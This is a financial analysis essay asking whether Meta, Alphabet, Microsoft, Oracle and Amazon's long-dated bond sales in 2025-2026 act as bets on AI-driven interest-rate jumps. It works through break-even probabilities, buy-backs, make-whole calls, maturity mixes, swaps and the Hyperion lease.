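Meta pays for the chance of that gain through its forty-year coupon, which is 1.55 points above its five-year coupon every year, whether or not rates jump. The *break-even probability* is the chance of a jump at which borrowing once for forty years costs the same on average as borrowing for five years eight times in a row. No published estimate appears to exist for an AI company, so the calculation below relies on stated assumptions.

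Assume first that, without a jump, Meta could renew its five-year debt at 4.20% every time. Assume also that if rates jump by J points in year T, the five-year rate rises by J, stays there, and catches the company just as it has to renew. Forty-year debt then costs $1.55 more a year per $100 until the jump and J − 1.55 less a year afterwards. If a dollar in 2060 counts the same as a dollar next year, the two strategies cost the same when

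p × J × (40 − T) = 1.55 × 40

With a five-point jump in year five, p is 62/175, or 35%.

A dollar in 2060 is worth less than a dollar next year, however, and much less if rates have jumped in the meantime. Suppose Meta discounts at 5% a year before the jump and at 5% plus J afterwards. Write A(m, r) = (1 − (1 + r)^(−m))/r for the present value of $1 a year for m years. The forty-year borrower's loss if rates never jump, L, and gain if they do, W, are

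L = 1.55 × A(40, 5%)

W = (J − 1.55) × A(40 − T, 5% + J)/1.05^T − 1.55 × A(T, 5%)

and the break-even probability is L/(L + W). For a five-point jump in year five, L is $26.60 and W is $19.40, so p is 58%. Discounting raises the figure so much because the extra interest starts at once, while most of the savings arrive decades later in a world where future money is cheap.

Assuming that the five-year rate would otherwise stay at 4.20% for forty years makes long debt look too expensive. Part of the gap between the long-term and five-year rates reflects an expected rise in short-term rates and the chance that Meta will be a weaker company in 2050, and a company that kept renewing short-term debt would pay for both. The table's last three columns therefore treat half the gap as a cost that short-term borrowers would eventually face anyway. "Never" means that long debt costs more even if the jump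 in rates is certain.

| Size of jump | Full gap, year 5 | Full gap, year 10 | Full gap, year 20 | Half gap, year 5 | Half gap, year 10 | Half gap, year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 80% | never | never | 44% | 59% | never |
| 5 points | 58% | 77% | never | 32% | 42% | 77% |
| 10 points | 42% | 55% | 98% | 23% | 30% | 52% |

Other companies face a similar price. Alphabet sold dollar bonds in February 2026 with a coupon of 4.100% for five years and 5.750% for forty years, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $20 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026). Using that gap of 1.65 percentage points changes the 58% in the table to 61%.

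On these numbers, a forty-year bond is a poor bet on AI unless interest rates jump a lot and fairly soon. A company that put the chance of transformative AI within a decade at one in ten would expect to lose money by issuing one. Even with half the gap and a ten-point jump in rates, the chance would have to be at least about one in four for the company to break even.

Yields can jump before transformative AI arrives, because they move when bond buyers change their expectations. Chow and colleagues estimated how far the thirty-year real rate would rise if investors adopted various timelines. A 50% chance of transformative AI within five years would add 13 percentage points, a 50% chance within ten years would add 6.5, and a 20% chance by 2043 would add only 1.1. With a rise of 1.1 points, long debt would come out ahead only if the rise came in year five and the gap were halved, and then by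 only about $0.30 per $100. A treasurer who borrows long as a bet on AI is therefore betting that other people will come to share a short timeline while the debt still has many years to run.

A company's decision to borrow for forty years does not show that it puts the chance of a jump in rates above break-even. Break-even is the threshold for a company that cares only about average cost. A company that would struggle to renew its debt at 10% might pay for protection even if it thought a jump unlikely.

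### Collecting the gain

The simplest way for an issuer to realize the gain is to keep the notes outstanding. After the five-point rise in rates, Meta would still pay $57.50 a year on each $1,000, while a rival selling similar notes would pay $107.50. On $4.5 billion of notes, the difference is $225 million a year. Meta's gain would consist entirely of avoided interest, with no payment received.

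A company can also buy its bonds back for less than it borrowed. In April 2024, British American Tobacco (2024) offered to buy back several long bonds it had sold when rates were low. For notes due in 2052 with a 2.25% coupon, it paid £448.83 per £1,000 of face value. Holders of £385.5 million of the £650 million outstanding accepted, and the company cancelled that debt for about £173 million. Across the six bond issues it bought, it retired about £1.83 billion of debt for £1.2 billion, at the exchange rates in its announcement.

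Litvinskis explains in *Buy back one bond, get one free* that a company's accounts carry a bond at roughly its face value whatever its market price, so paying 45 pence to cancel £1 of debt cuts its reported debt by the full £1. That can help with credit ratings. The 2052 notes had been trading just below 43% of face value, and their issuer paid somewhat more than that to persuade holders to sell.

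The gain arose when rates went up, though, and a buy-back only turns it into a smaller debt. A company without spare cash would have to borrow the £449 at the new rate. On British American Tobacco's terms, it would then pay about £29 a year in interest instead of £22.50, but owe £449 in 2052 instead of £1,000. At market rates the two debts are worth about the same. Repurchases also depend on who owns the bonds, and holders of about 40% of the 2052 notes didn't take the offer. A US issuer would generally owe tax on the discount as well.

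Because companies seldom do this, most of the gains on old debt are not visible. Alphabet (2026) estimated that its notes had a market value of $94.9 billion on June 30, 2026, against a face value of about $99.4 billion. If the notes it sold in 2020 that are due in 2050 and 2060 both yield 5.15%, they account for about $2 billion of that $4.5 billion difference, although they make up less than 5% of the debt. Yields were very low in 2020 and rose a lot afterwards, which is enough to explain this gain without a theory of AI.

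Meta has a paper gain on its 2025 notes too. According to BamSEC, it sold new forty-year notes in May 2026 with a coupon of 6.450%, 0.70 points higher than on the 2025 notes, sold six months earlier. If the new coupon is close to the market rate, the older notes had lost about 10% of their value, or $450 million on the $4.5 billion. At least some of the rise came from higher Treasury yields. TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* puts the thirty-year Treasury yield at 5.25%, up from 4.66% on the day of Meta's 2025 sale.

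### If rates fall instead

A US homeowner with a fixed-rate mortgage can usually refinance when rates fall. Meta's right to repay early, known as a *make-whole call*, looks similar but is worth far less.

*Investment Grade Bond Optional Redemption Executive Summary* (2024), from the US securities industry trade group SIFMA, describes the standard way to calculate what a company must pay bondholders to redeem a bond early. The company discounts every remaining payment at the current Treasury yield plus a small margin set when the bond was sold. Because this margin is usually much smaller than the company's credit spread, the company normally pays more than the bond's market price.

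Suppose that five years after Meta's sale all rates have *fallen* by two points, and take the margin to be 0.20 points. Meta could now borrow for 35 years at about 3.76%, and its old notes would trade at about $139 per $100. The redemption price would be higher, about $164, because it is set by discounting the remaining payments at only 2.86%. Borrowing $164 at 3.76% to redeem the notes would raise Meta's yearly interest from $5.75 to $6.15 and leave it owing $64 more at maturity, so it would have no reason to redeem.

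If rates rise, the clause is also useless, because the redemption price typically cannot drop below face value, according to *Indexing a Bond's Call Price*, a study of 318 bonds with make-whole clauses. Meta would therefore have to pay $100 to redeem a bond that trades at $55, which would give its gain to the bondholders. To keep the gain, it would have to ask them to sell, as British American Tobacco did. Most of the finance chiefs surveyed believed that the clause cost them nothing, but *Indexing a Bond's Call Price* found that it adds about 0.11 percentage points to the yield investors demand.

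The clause has sensible uses, such as retiring a bond whose terms would obstruct a merger, but it doesn't protect the issuer against falling rates. Several large companies sold century bonds in the 1990s, and rates then fell for decades, as The Daily Economy recounts. The issuer can also lose more from a fall in rates than it gains from a similar rise. A rise of five points saves Meta about $45 per $100 borrowed. If the rate on its debt fell by 4.75 points, to 1%, the remaining payments would be worth about $240, so Meta would be $140 worse off.

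### When AI makes goods cheaper

That lopsidedness matters because Meta's gain depends on the nominal rate, and AI could lower the nominal rate by making goods cheaper even while it raises the real rate.

Suppose AI raises the real rate by five points and people had expected inflation of 2.5% a year. If inflation stays at 2.5%, the nominal rate rises by five points and Meta gains $45 per $100. If cheaper goods bring inflation down to zero, the nominal rate rises by 2.5 points and Meta gains $29. If prices fall by 2.5% a year, the nominal rate doesn't change and Meta gains nothing, even though the real rate has still risen by five points.

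In that last case Meta's debt also becomes harder to bear. The $1,000 that Meta must repay in 2065 would buy what $421 buys in 2030 if inflation were 2.5%, but what $2,426 buys in 2030 if prices fell by 2.5% a year. Short-term debt would help little, because a company that renewed its debt every five years would also pay an unchanged nominal rate while prices fell.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, made a more extreme guess. He said that within about three years AI and robots would raise output faster than the money supply, and that there might then be deflation and "interest rates go to zero" (Fortune, 2025). He thought this would make the US national debt a smaller problem, which might be true for a government that can keep renewing short-term debt at zero interest. But a company that had promised 5.75% until 2065 would be in the same position as the century-bond issuers of the 1990s,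 and falling prices would also increase the real burden of its debt, as deflation does for debt in general (Fortune, 2026).

Most of the commentators in the first article expect AI to slow the rise in prices without reversing it. A central bank with a 2% inflation target would also resist a lasting fall in prices, and if it hit the target, nominal rates would rise roughly one for one with real rates. Musk would reply that the money supply can't grow fast enough to keep up with output. That seems doubtful because central banks can create money without limit, though they have sometimes missed their targets for years, usually when growth was much slower than the growth considered here.

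The rise in long Treasury yields in 2026 was mainly a rise in real yields, an inflation strategist at Barclays told BNN Bloomberg (2026), whereas in a typical inflation scare long-run inflation expectations jump. If that is right, the paper gain on Meta's notes is also a gain in purchasing power.

A treasurer who was confident that real rates would rise but unsure about inflation would, in principle, prefer to issue inflation-linked bonds. Their payments fall when prices do, which fixes the real rate and removes the deflation risk. Large US companies rarely sell such bonds. The nearest practical substitute is ordinary fixed-rate debt, which combines a bet on real rates with a bet that AI won't bring deflation.

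### The payoff in four worlds

The calculations so far assume that Meta still exists and is about as strong as before when rates jump. Transformative AI could easily make it much stronger or much weaker, or kill everyone. The table compares forty-year debt with repeated five-year debt in four scenarios, using the discounting and the full 1.55-point gap from the break-even calculation. A positive number means the forty-year borrower does better.

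| World | What happens to Meta's borrowing rate | Value of long debt over short, per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast growth, and Meta is a winner | Rises 5 points in year 5 | +$19 |
| Fast growth, and rivals displace Meta | Rises 10 points in year 5, half from a wider credit spread | +$37, if Meta survives |
| Human extinction in year 5, without warning | No change beforehand | −$7 |
| No transformative AI | No change | −$27 |

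If Meta wins, the gain hardly matters. On $4.5 billion of notes, it comes to about $870 million in present value, less than 0.1% of Meta's $1.49 trillion market value in June 2026. Meta's managers might regret not borrowing more, but they would have little reason to care what rate they paid.

The displaced company needs the cheap debt far more. Its revenue is shrinking, investors doubt its future, and a five-year borrower in that position would have to refinance at 14.2%. The forty-year borrower has no repayment due until 2065, which gives it time to change its business or sell its data centers. But if the company goes bankrupt anyway, its shareholders get nothing, however low the coupon was.

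The companies that borrow to build AI may not be the ones that profit from it. Ashok Bhatia, head of fixed income at the investment firm Neuberger Berman, asked in Axios' *Big Tech bets big on bonds* whether the hyperscalers are "the economic winners". He pointed out that the companies that borrowed to drill for shale oil were not, and that everybody else benefited. AI could likewise speed up growth enough to raise interest rates while competition leaves the owners of data centers with thin profits.

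Chow and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year. If that person borrows $10 at zero interest, they expect to repay only $5 on average, so they should borrow even at quite high rates. This reasoning applies to someone who spends the money now, on what the essay calls "wild parties" or on charity. Meta spends borrowed money on data centers, which earn it back over many years and only if there are still customers. A management that expected extinction would have more reason to borrow and pay the cash out to shareholders than to build anything.

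Long-term debt has no particular advantage over short-term debt if humanity goes extinct. Neither a five-year borrower nor a forty-year borrower repays a loan that falls due after everyone is dead, and the forty-year borrower has paid more interest in the meantime. The exception is an extinction that bond buyers expect. The Ramsey rule predicts that yields would then climb for some years beforehand, and a company with long-term debt would pay less interest during that time.

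Without transformative AI, Meta pays for protection it turns out not to need. The $27 cost is probably an overestimate, because a short-term borrower would have ended up paying some of the gap between Meta's five-year and forty-year rates anyway as it refinanced. If only half the gap is counted, the cost is about $13.

Long fixed-rate debt therefore helps the borrower most if AI makes the economy boom but the borrower falls behind its competitors. Someone at Meta who was sure of both the boom and the company's success would have only a weak reason to sell forty-year bonds, while someone who feared that Meta would lose out in the boom would have a much stronger one. The second person might have a short AI timeline, but could just as well be worried about an ordinary downturn in which lenders turn against heavily indebted technology companies, because a wider credit spread makes existing fixed-rate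 debt more valuable to its issuer whether or not the economy is growing.

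## The bonds that big technology firms sold in 2025 and 2026

The gains calculated so far are for single bonds, but large companies sell bonds in sets. One sale often has six to ten parts, due in anywhere from two or three years to forty, and news coverage tends to focus on the longest. A company that expected interest rates to jump would want to raise most of its money from the long parts. Meta and Alphabet instead raised about half or more of the money in their large dollar-bond sales from bonds due within ten years.

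### The main sales and their terms

On the day of a sale, investors place orders for each part of it, and the banks running the sale lower the spread while demand holds up. The last column of the table gives the highest total that orders reached. Spreads are in percentage points over government bond yields.

| Sale | Size | Maturities | Coupon, longest part | Spread, longest part | Peak orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
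| Oracle, September 2025 | $18 billion | up to 40 years | – | 1.37 | – |
| Meta, October 30, 2025 | $30 billion | 5 to 40 years | 5.750% | 1.10 | $125 billion |
| Alphabet, November 2025 | $17.5 billion | 3 to 50 years | 5.700% | 1.07 | – |
| Alphabet, February 9, 2026 | $20 billion | 3 to 40 years | 5.750% | under 1 | – |
| Alphabet, February 10, 2026 | £5.5 billion | 3 to 100 years | 6.125% | 1.2 | – |
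| Meta, April 30, 2026 | $25 billion | 5 to 40 years | 6.450% | – | $96 billion |
| Amazon, July 2026 | $25 billion | 3 to 40 years | – | – | $62 billion |
| Alphabet, August 6, 2026 | $25 billion | 2 to 40 years | – | 1.30 | $115 billion |
| Microsoft, October 29, 2026 | $25 billion | 2 to 40 years | 6.25% (30-year part) | 0.95 (30-year part) | over $100 billion |

Amazon sold $15 billion of bonds in November 2025, and Oracle sold $25 billion in February 2026. *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Amazon then sold $37 billion on March 10, 2026, plus €14.5 billion in Europe the same week. Nvidia sold $25 billion in June, its first bond sale since 2021. Amazon's July sale was smaller than its March sale, although *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) called the July sale the company's largest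 of the year.

Meta's October 2025 bond sale drew $125 billion of orders, the most for any corporate bond sale until then, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Jumbo Bond Sale Draws Record $125 Billion of Orders* (2025). The previous record was $120 billion, set in 2018 when the pharmacy chain CVS borrowed to buy the insurer Aetna. Oracle and Amazon also appear to have drawn more than $115 billion of orders each in early 2026, based on the ranking in Dina's *Alphabet borrowed $25bn for AI. Even it had to pay up* (2026).

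Peak orders exaggerate demand, though, because investors can withdraw. Stanciuc reported that orders for Amazon's July bonds fell from $62 billion to $41 billion after the banks trimmed the spread, which left about $1.60 of orders for each dollar of bonds. The totals also cover every part of a sale, so they don't show how many investors wanted the forty-year notes.

Lenders became more demanding during 2026. Meta paid higher spreads in April than in October 2025 on nearly all six parts of its bond sale, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026). Alphabet paid a spread of less than one percentage point on its forty-year dollar notes in February. In August it first offered 1.55 points on its longest bond and settled at 1.30. Dina (2026) reported in *Big Tech's AI debt hits $350bn and heads to Europe* that the rating agency S&P cut Oracle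 to one notch above junk in July. A company that expected spreads to rise could have sold long bonds early to fix its own spread, whatever it thought about interest rates in the rest of the economy.

Microsoft was the last of the five hyperscalers to join the bond sales. It had not sold investment-grade bonds in the US for more than nine years, according to *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says* (Azhar, 2026). It was the only one of the five still generating more cash than it spent. The day before the news of the sale, finance chief Amy Hood told investors that Microsoft would seek more outside funding "when we believe it is attractive to do so". *Storslam för Microsoft* (Söderlund, 2026) reported that investors ordered more than four times the amount on offer.

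When Microsoft returned to the bond market in October 2026 after a long absence, it sold ten-year notes at a spread of 0.65 percentage points over Treasuries, down from 0.85 in January 2017, according to Atkins. But the coupon rose from 3.3% to 5.55%, because Treasury yields were much higher. The $4 billion of ten-year notes from 2017 fall due in February 2027, and replacing them at the new rate would cost Microsoft $90 million more a year.

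Microsoft's forty-year notes from the same 2017 sale pay 4.5% until 2057. In late October 2026 they yielded 6.07%, which implies a price of about $78 per $100 of face value. That is a paper loss for the holders and a paper gain for Microsoft of about $22 per $100 on any notes still outstanding. Microsoft sold the notes nearly six years before ChatGPT came out.

In 2026, Microsoft's thirty-year coupon was 1.05 points above its five-year coupon, while Meta's gap a year earlier was 1.43 points. The earlier calculation for Meta's forty-year notes assumed a five-point jump in rates in year five and counted the full gap as a cost. Under the same assumptions, the break-even probability for a thirty-year bond is 53% with Meta's gap and 41% with Microsoft's. Microsoft's gap was smaller partly because of its top credit rating, which lenders expect to last.

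### Alphabet's hundred-year bond

The longest bond of the boom is £1 billion of Alphabet notes due in 2126, with a coupon of 6.125%. They were one of five parts of Alphabet's first sterling bond offering, on February 10, 2026. Axios put the spread on the notes at 1.2 percentage points over UK government bonds. Governments and universities usually issue century bonds, and no technology company had sold one since Motorola in 1997, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Google’s borrowing binge*.

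The other £4.5 billion of Alphabet's sterling bonds matures much sooner on average. Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Record Inaugural £5.5 Billion and CHF 3.055 Billion Bonds Issuances* (2026) lists £750 million due in 2029 and £1.25 billion due in 2032. Alphabet will therefore have to repay £2 billion by 2032, twice the amount due in 2126.

Alphabet had also sold $20 billion of dollar bonds the day before, after first aiming for $15 billion. At about $1.37 to the pound and $1.30 to the franc, the week's borrowing came to roughly $31.5 billion, and the century bond was about 4% of it. (Axios gave $32 billion as the total for the pound and franc bonds alone, which at these exchange rates come to about $11.5 billion.)

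The yearly interest on the century bond is £61 million. Alphabet held $126.8 billion of cash at the end of 2025, Gerut reported, so it could have covered the amount it borrowed with about 1% of its cash. A bond this small is weak evidence of what Alphabet's managers expect over the next hundred years. The earlier calculations also showed that the bond's last seventy years add little to the gain from an early jump in rates.

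### Adding up the totals

Estimates of how much the hyperscalers have borrowed differ by tens of billions of dollars, mostly because they cover different bonds. The narrowest estimate comes from the data company PitchBook, which counts ordinary bonds that the five hyperscalers sold in the US market. Atkins gives PitchBook's totals as less than $17 billion in 2024, $93.3 billion in 2025 and $182.0 billion in 2026 up to October 30.

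Both recent totals can be reproduced by adding up individual bond sales. The 2026 sales add up to $182 billion: Oracle's $25 billion, Alphabet's $20 billion and $25 billion, Amazon's $37 billion and $25 billion, Meta's $25 billion and Microsoft's $25 billion. The 2025 sales add up to $93.3 billion: Meta's $30 billion, Oracle's $25.8 billion in two sales, Alphabet's $22.5 billion in two sales and Amazon's $15 billion. The totals exclude Nvidia, as well as the rocket company SpaceX and the software company Salesforce, which each sold $25 billion in 2026.

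Between January and July 2026 the hyperscalers sold about $194 billion of bonds, which Dina puts at almost 80% more than a year before. That growth rate implies an earlier total of about $108 billion, which must be for the whole of 2025, because the five had sold only about $13 billion in dollars by the end of July 2025. PitchBook's figure of $93.3 billion leaves out bonds in other currencies. Adding the €6.75 billion of bonds that Alphabet sold in spring 2025 and the €6.5 billion it sold in November, together worth about $15 billion, also gives roughly $108 billion.

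Alphabet's August sale and Microsoft's October sale brought the worldwide total for 2026 to at least $244 billion by the end of October.

Gerut's figure for 2025 is $121 billion, which is $27.7 billion more than PitchBook's total. The difference is close to the roughly $27 billion of bonds that a venture part-owned by Meta sold privately in October 2025 to build a data center. Gerut's count probably includes those bonds, though the match could be a coincidence. Others compare the $121 billion with an average of about $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024.

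The widest count also includes companies that build data centers for others. Together with hyperscalers, they raised more than $313 billion in 2026, almost three times as much as in all of 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026).

Alphabet has borrowed the most in currencies other than the dollar. Dina reported that by its August sale it had sold more than $114 billion of debt since the start of 2025, in dollars, euros, pounds, francs, yen and Canadian dollars. Its four sales of dollar bonds account for $67.5 billion, or about 59%. In May 2026 it sold €9 billion and 9.5 billion Canadian dollars of notes, according to a securities filing by Alphabet (2026), and the shortest euro notes, due in 2030, pay 3.2%.

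These totals all rose steeply, but they measure how much the companies needed to borrow. A company would need a lot of money in 2026 whether it had a short AI timeline or just many orders for computing power. Its views about interest rates should show up in how it divided its borrowing between short and long bonds.

### How much of the money was long-term

The size of every part is known for eight sales by three of the companies, so the shares can be calculated exactly. Microsoft's figures come from its press releases on the 2016 and 2017 sales (Microsoft 2016; Microsoft 2017). Alphabet's come from Davis Polk's notice of the 2020 sale and Cleary Gottlieb's list of the parts of the February 2026 dollar sale. Meta's come from a securities filing (Meta 2022), the *Prospectus Supplement* for each of its 2023 and 2024 sales, and its 2025 term sheet.

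The last column gives the issuer's gain per $100 borrowed, across the whole sale, if rates jump by five percentage points five years after the sale. It uses the gains calculated earlier for five-, ten-, thirty- and forty-year bonds, and the same method gives gains of about $9 for seven-year notes and $37 for twenty-year notes. The calculation assumes every sale has the coupons of Meta's 2025 bonds, so the differences between sales come only from the mix of maturities. Shares may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

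| Sale | Size | 10 years or less | Over 10 and up to 30 years | Over 30 years | Average maturity | Gain per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, August 2016 | $19.75 billion | 54% | 34% | 11% | 17 years | $24 |
| Microsoft, January 2017 | $17 billion | 56% | 32% | 12% | 17 years | $24 |
| Alphabet, August 2020 | $10 billion | 43% | 38% | 20% | 21 years | $30 |
| Meta, August 2022 | $10 billion | 58% | 28% | 15% | 19 years | $25 |
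| Meta, May 2023 | $8.5 billion | 50% | 29% | 21% | 21 years | $27 |
| Meta, August 2024 | $10.5 billion | 43% | 31% | 26% | 23 years | $31 |
| Meta, October 2025 | $30 billion | 48% | 37% | 15% | 19 years | $27 |
| Alphabet, February 2026 | $20 billion | 64% | 28% | 9% | 15 years | $21 |

Microsoft's two old bond sales are a useful baseline because they helped pay for its purchase of LinkedIn and had nothing to do with AI data centers. Even so, Microsoft raised more than a tenth of the money with forty-year bonds. The bonds Meta sold during the AI boom had a somewhat longer mix of maturities than Microsoft's, and Alphabet's had a shorter one.

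Meta's 2024 sale complicates the small test of its bonds at the start. The share of forty-year notes rose between 2022 and 2023 and reached 26% in 2024, as one would expect if Meta were becoming more worried about a jump in rates, but it fell back to 15% in October 2025. Meta may simply have borrowed more at forty years in 2024 because the rate was better. Its forty-year coupon was 5.55% that year, compared with 5.75% in both 2023 and 2025.

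Bonds with maturities over thirty years made up 20% of Alphabet's dollar sale in 2020, 16% in November 2025 (all fifty-year notes) and 9% in February 2026. Alphabet therefore moved toward shorter dollar debt while AI improved greatly, which is the opposite of what the lock-in reading predicts. However, Alphabet could borrow for forty years at 2.25% in 2020, and almost any company would have borrowed long at that rate.

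Adding the century bond to Alphabet's February dollar sale raises the average maturity from 15 years to about 21. But if UK rates jump as much as US rates, it raises Alphabet's gain from the jump only from $21 to $22 per $100. Analysts usually quote average maturity, which can be very misleading for judging a bet on AI.

A company confident that rates would jump within five or ten years could have gained far more by selling only thirty-year bonds than with any of these mixes. If Meta had raised all $30 billion that way, it would gain about $43.50 per $100 from such a jump, compared with $27 for the mix it chose. Alphabet's February mix would bring less than half of the $43.50. Selling only long bonds would have cost more in interest, though, and investors might not have bought $30 billion of a single thirty-year bond at a reasonable price.

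That limit on demand is the main reason to be cautious when comparing shares over time. Meta's 2025 sale was about three times the size of its 2024 sale. If a limited number of investors want forty-year notes, the share of such notes will fall as sales grow, even if the company wants to sell more. In dollars, Meta's forty-year borrowing rose from $2.75 billion in 2024 to $4.5 billion in 2025, and a supporter of the lock-in reading could say that Meta sold as much long debt as it could. The argument works less well for Alphabet, which sold $2.75 billion of fifty-year notes in November 2025 but only $1.75 billion of forty-year notes in a larger sale three months later, though the £1 billion century bond roughly makes up the difference.

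The shorter-term notes are harder to explain as a bet on AI. Meta's October 2025 sale included $4 billion due in 2030, and Alphabet's February 2026 dollar sale included $5.5 billion due by 2031. Alphabet's August sale and Microsoft's October sale both included notes due in as little as two years. If transformative AI arrived around 2030 and pushed up interest rates, the companies would have to pay those higher rates to refinance notes due around then. They may intend to repay the notes from cash instead. But a treasurer who planned to repay in five years and expected rates to jump would still have done better to sell thirty-year notes and keep the cash, which would by then earn much more in interest than the notes cost.

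The long notes still give Meta a large position in dollar terms. If interest rates jumped five points in year five, Meta would gain about $8.2 billion on the whole 2025 sale, or about 0.5% of its market value in June 2026. The forty-year notes would account for only $2.0 billion of that gain, and the less publicized thirty-year notes, of which Meta sold $6.5 billion, would account for $2.8 billion.

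## Loans, leases and swaps, and the debts of AI labs

The estimate that Meta would gain $8.2 billion on its 2025 bonds assumes that Meta pays the fixed rates on them. A company can exchange a fixed rate for a floating one through an interest-rate swap, which lists of bond sales don't show. It can also borrow through leases, or through separate companies that sell bonds under other names. An outsider would need to know about all of these, as well as the bonds, to work out what the company would gain from a jump in rates.

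### How a swap changes a loan

The two parties to a swap choose a sum, say $100, and pay each other interest on it without handing over the $100. One pays a fixed rate for the life of the contract. The other pays a market rate, usually SOFR, which tracks the cost of borrowing overnight against Treasuries.

Suppose a data-center company borrows $100 from a private lender at SOFR plus 2.25 points, then signs a swap in which it pays 3.75% and receives SOFR. The SOFR it receives cancels the SOFR it owes on the loan, so it pays 3.75 + 2.25 = 6.00% whatever happens to market rates. A company with a 5.75% bond can do the opposite by receiving 3.75% on a swap and paying SOFR, which makes its total cost SOFR plus 2.00 points. The table shows the yearly interest on $100 before and after a five-point jump in SOFR.

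| SOFR | Floating loan alone | Floating loan, paying fixed on a swap | Fixed bond alone | Fixed bond, receiving fixed on a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | $5.75 | $6.00 | $5.75 | $5.50 |
| 8.5% | $10.75 | $6.00 | $5.75 | $10.50 |

A swap protects only against changes in the general level of interest rates. When the loan falls due, the company must still find a new lender, who may want a much wider spread than 2.25 points, whereas a forty-year bond fixes the spread as well.

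A company can also sign a pay-fixed swap without borrowing anything. A treasurer who felt sure that AI would push rates up could bet on it this way without having to find buyers for forty-year notes, though the company might have to post cash as collateral if rates fell. A swap is a more direct way to make this bet than issuing long bonds, but it wouldn't appear in a list of bond sales.

### The swaps of late 2025

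Private lenders usually prefer floating rates, while data center owners usually want fixed ones. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls argued in a February 2026 Dallas Fed note, *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, that these owners were therefore likely to pair private floating-rate loans with pay-fixed swaps. Banks and other financial firms, which sold about 38% of investment-grade bonds in 2025, typically do the reverse, swapping fixed-rate debt into floating.

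The note estimates that data-center borrowers may have signed swaps worth $50 billion or more in *10-year equivalents* in the last quarter of 2025. This unit converts debts of different lengths into the amount of ten-year bonds with the same sensitivity to interest rates. At the coupons on Meta's 2025 bonds, $50 billion of 10-year equivalents would be about $88 billion of five-year debt or $27 billion of thirty-year debt.

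The $50 billion figure rests on what the note calls "anecdotal evidence from market participants". The three economists also found indirect evidence of the swaps. Heavy demand to pay fixed rates should raise long-term swap rates relative to Treasury yields, and they had risen on two of the three measures the economists used. This is consistent with the swaps but doesn't show how large they are. When BNN Bloomberg reported the figure in June 2026, the source was again Ramaswamy, who thought the amount had probably grown since.

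De Vere and colleagues expected AI-related companies to sell bonds worth up to $360 billion in 10-year equivalents during 2026. If the swap estimate is right, swaps at the pace of late 2025 would add $200 billion a year, so counting only bonds would miss more than a third of the long-term fixed-rate borrowing. But most of the missing borrowing is by companies that borrow privately, which the largest technology firms have little need to do.

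### What Meta and Oracle left at fixed rates

Meta (2026) reported in its quarterly accounts that its long-term debt consisted entirely of fixed-rate notes at the end of March 2026, with a book value of $58.75 billion. Meta had probably not used swaps to turn these notes into floating-rate debt. A company that does so normally adjusts the notes' book value as interest rates move, but the book value of Meta's notes hardly changed during the quarter, while their market value fell by $1.28 billion.

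There is also no sign in Meta's accounts of a direct bet on higher interest rates. A pay-fixed swap that had gained value would appear among the assets Meta reports at market value, which are cash funds, time deposits, bonds, shares and $113 million of unspecified other assets. This isn't proof, since a swap that had lost value would count as a liability.

Meta also owned $53.4 billion of bonds that all mature within five years, nearly as much as it owed on its own much longer notes. If interest rates jumped, Meta could reinvest that money at the new rates while still paying the old ones on its debt, which is the position a company expecting a jump would want. But Meta had about $42 billion of non-cancelable commitments due in the rest of 2026, and a company with bills that large would keep its savings in short-term bonds whatever it thought about AI.

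Oracle likewise borrowed almost entirely at fixed rates. Only $500 million of the $14.0 billion of notes it sold in the year to May 2025 pay a floating rate, and about 41% of the total falls due in 2054 or later (Oracle, 2025). Oracle also had a $5.6 billion loan due in August 2027, and loans of this type usually have a floating rate. It planned to use the money from the notes first to repay older debts, including notes due between late 2024 and mid-2026. Some of Oracle's longest bonds from the start of the AI boom therefore replaced short-term debt from before the boom.

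### Hyperion, a lease with an exit

On October 21, 2025, nine days before it sold its forty-year notes, Meta (2025) announced a joint venture to build Hyperion, a data-center campus in Louisiana. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private investment firm, own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. The buildings, power, cooling and network connections will cost about $27 billion. Meta will rent the whole campus, but its leases run for only four years at first.

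The venture's debt lasts far longer. PE Insights' *Blue Owl and Meta close record $30bn financing* reports that the venture will repay it gradually until it matures in 2049, and names PIMCO as the anchor lender. The leases begin in 2029 and Meta may renew them for up to twenty years in total, so they could also run until 2049, but Meta can leave as early as 2033.

Meta guaranteed part of the campus's value for the first sixteen years. This *residual value guarantee* starts at about $28 billion and shrinks over time. If Meta ends a lease and certain other conditions hold, it must pay any shortfall between the property's value at that time and the guaranteed amount.

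As a rough example, if the venture pays only interest until 2029 and then makes equal payments for twenty years, it will still owe about $24 billion in 2033. Suppose Meta leaves that year, the guarantee has shrunk to the size of the remaining debt, and the campus is worth only $10 billion because chips have changed or there is too much computing power. Meta would owe the venture $14 billion, the bondholders would get their money back, and Blue Owl's funds would lose their investment. The bondholders would lose money if Meta could not pay or if the guarantee fell faster than the debt.

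Until at least the mid-2040s, Meta therefore bears most of the risk that nobody wants the campus. It puts its maximum loss at $45.99 billion, the sum of its investment, the first four years of rent ($12.31 billion), future funding and the guarantee. The bondholders bear the risk of rising interest rates, because their coupon is fixed until 2049.

Despite that exposure, Meta leaves the venture's debt off its balance sheet, arguing that it doesn't control the decisions that matter most to the venture's results, such as finding future tenants and selling buildings. Its auditor, EY, accepted the argument but described the decision as especially difficult to judge. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) says other companies probably can't count on copying the structure, since another auditor might refuse to approve it.

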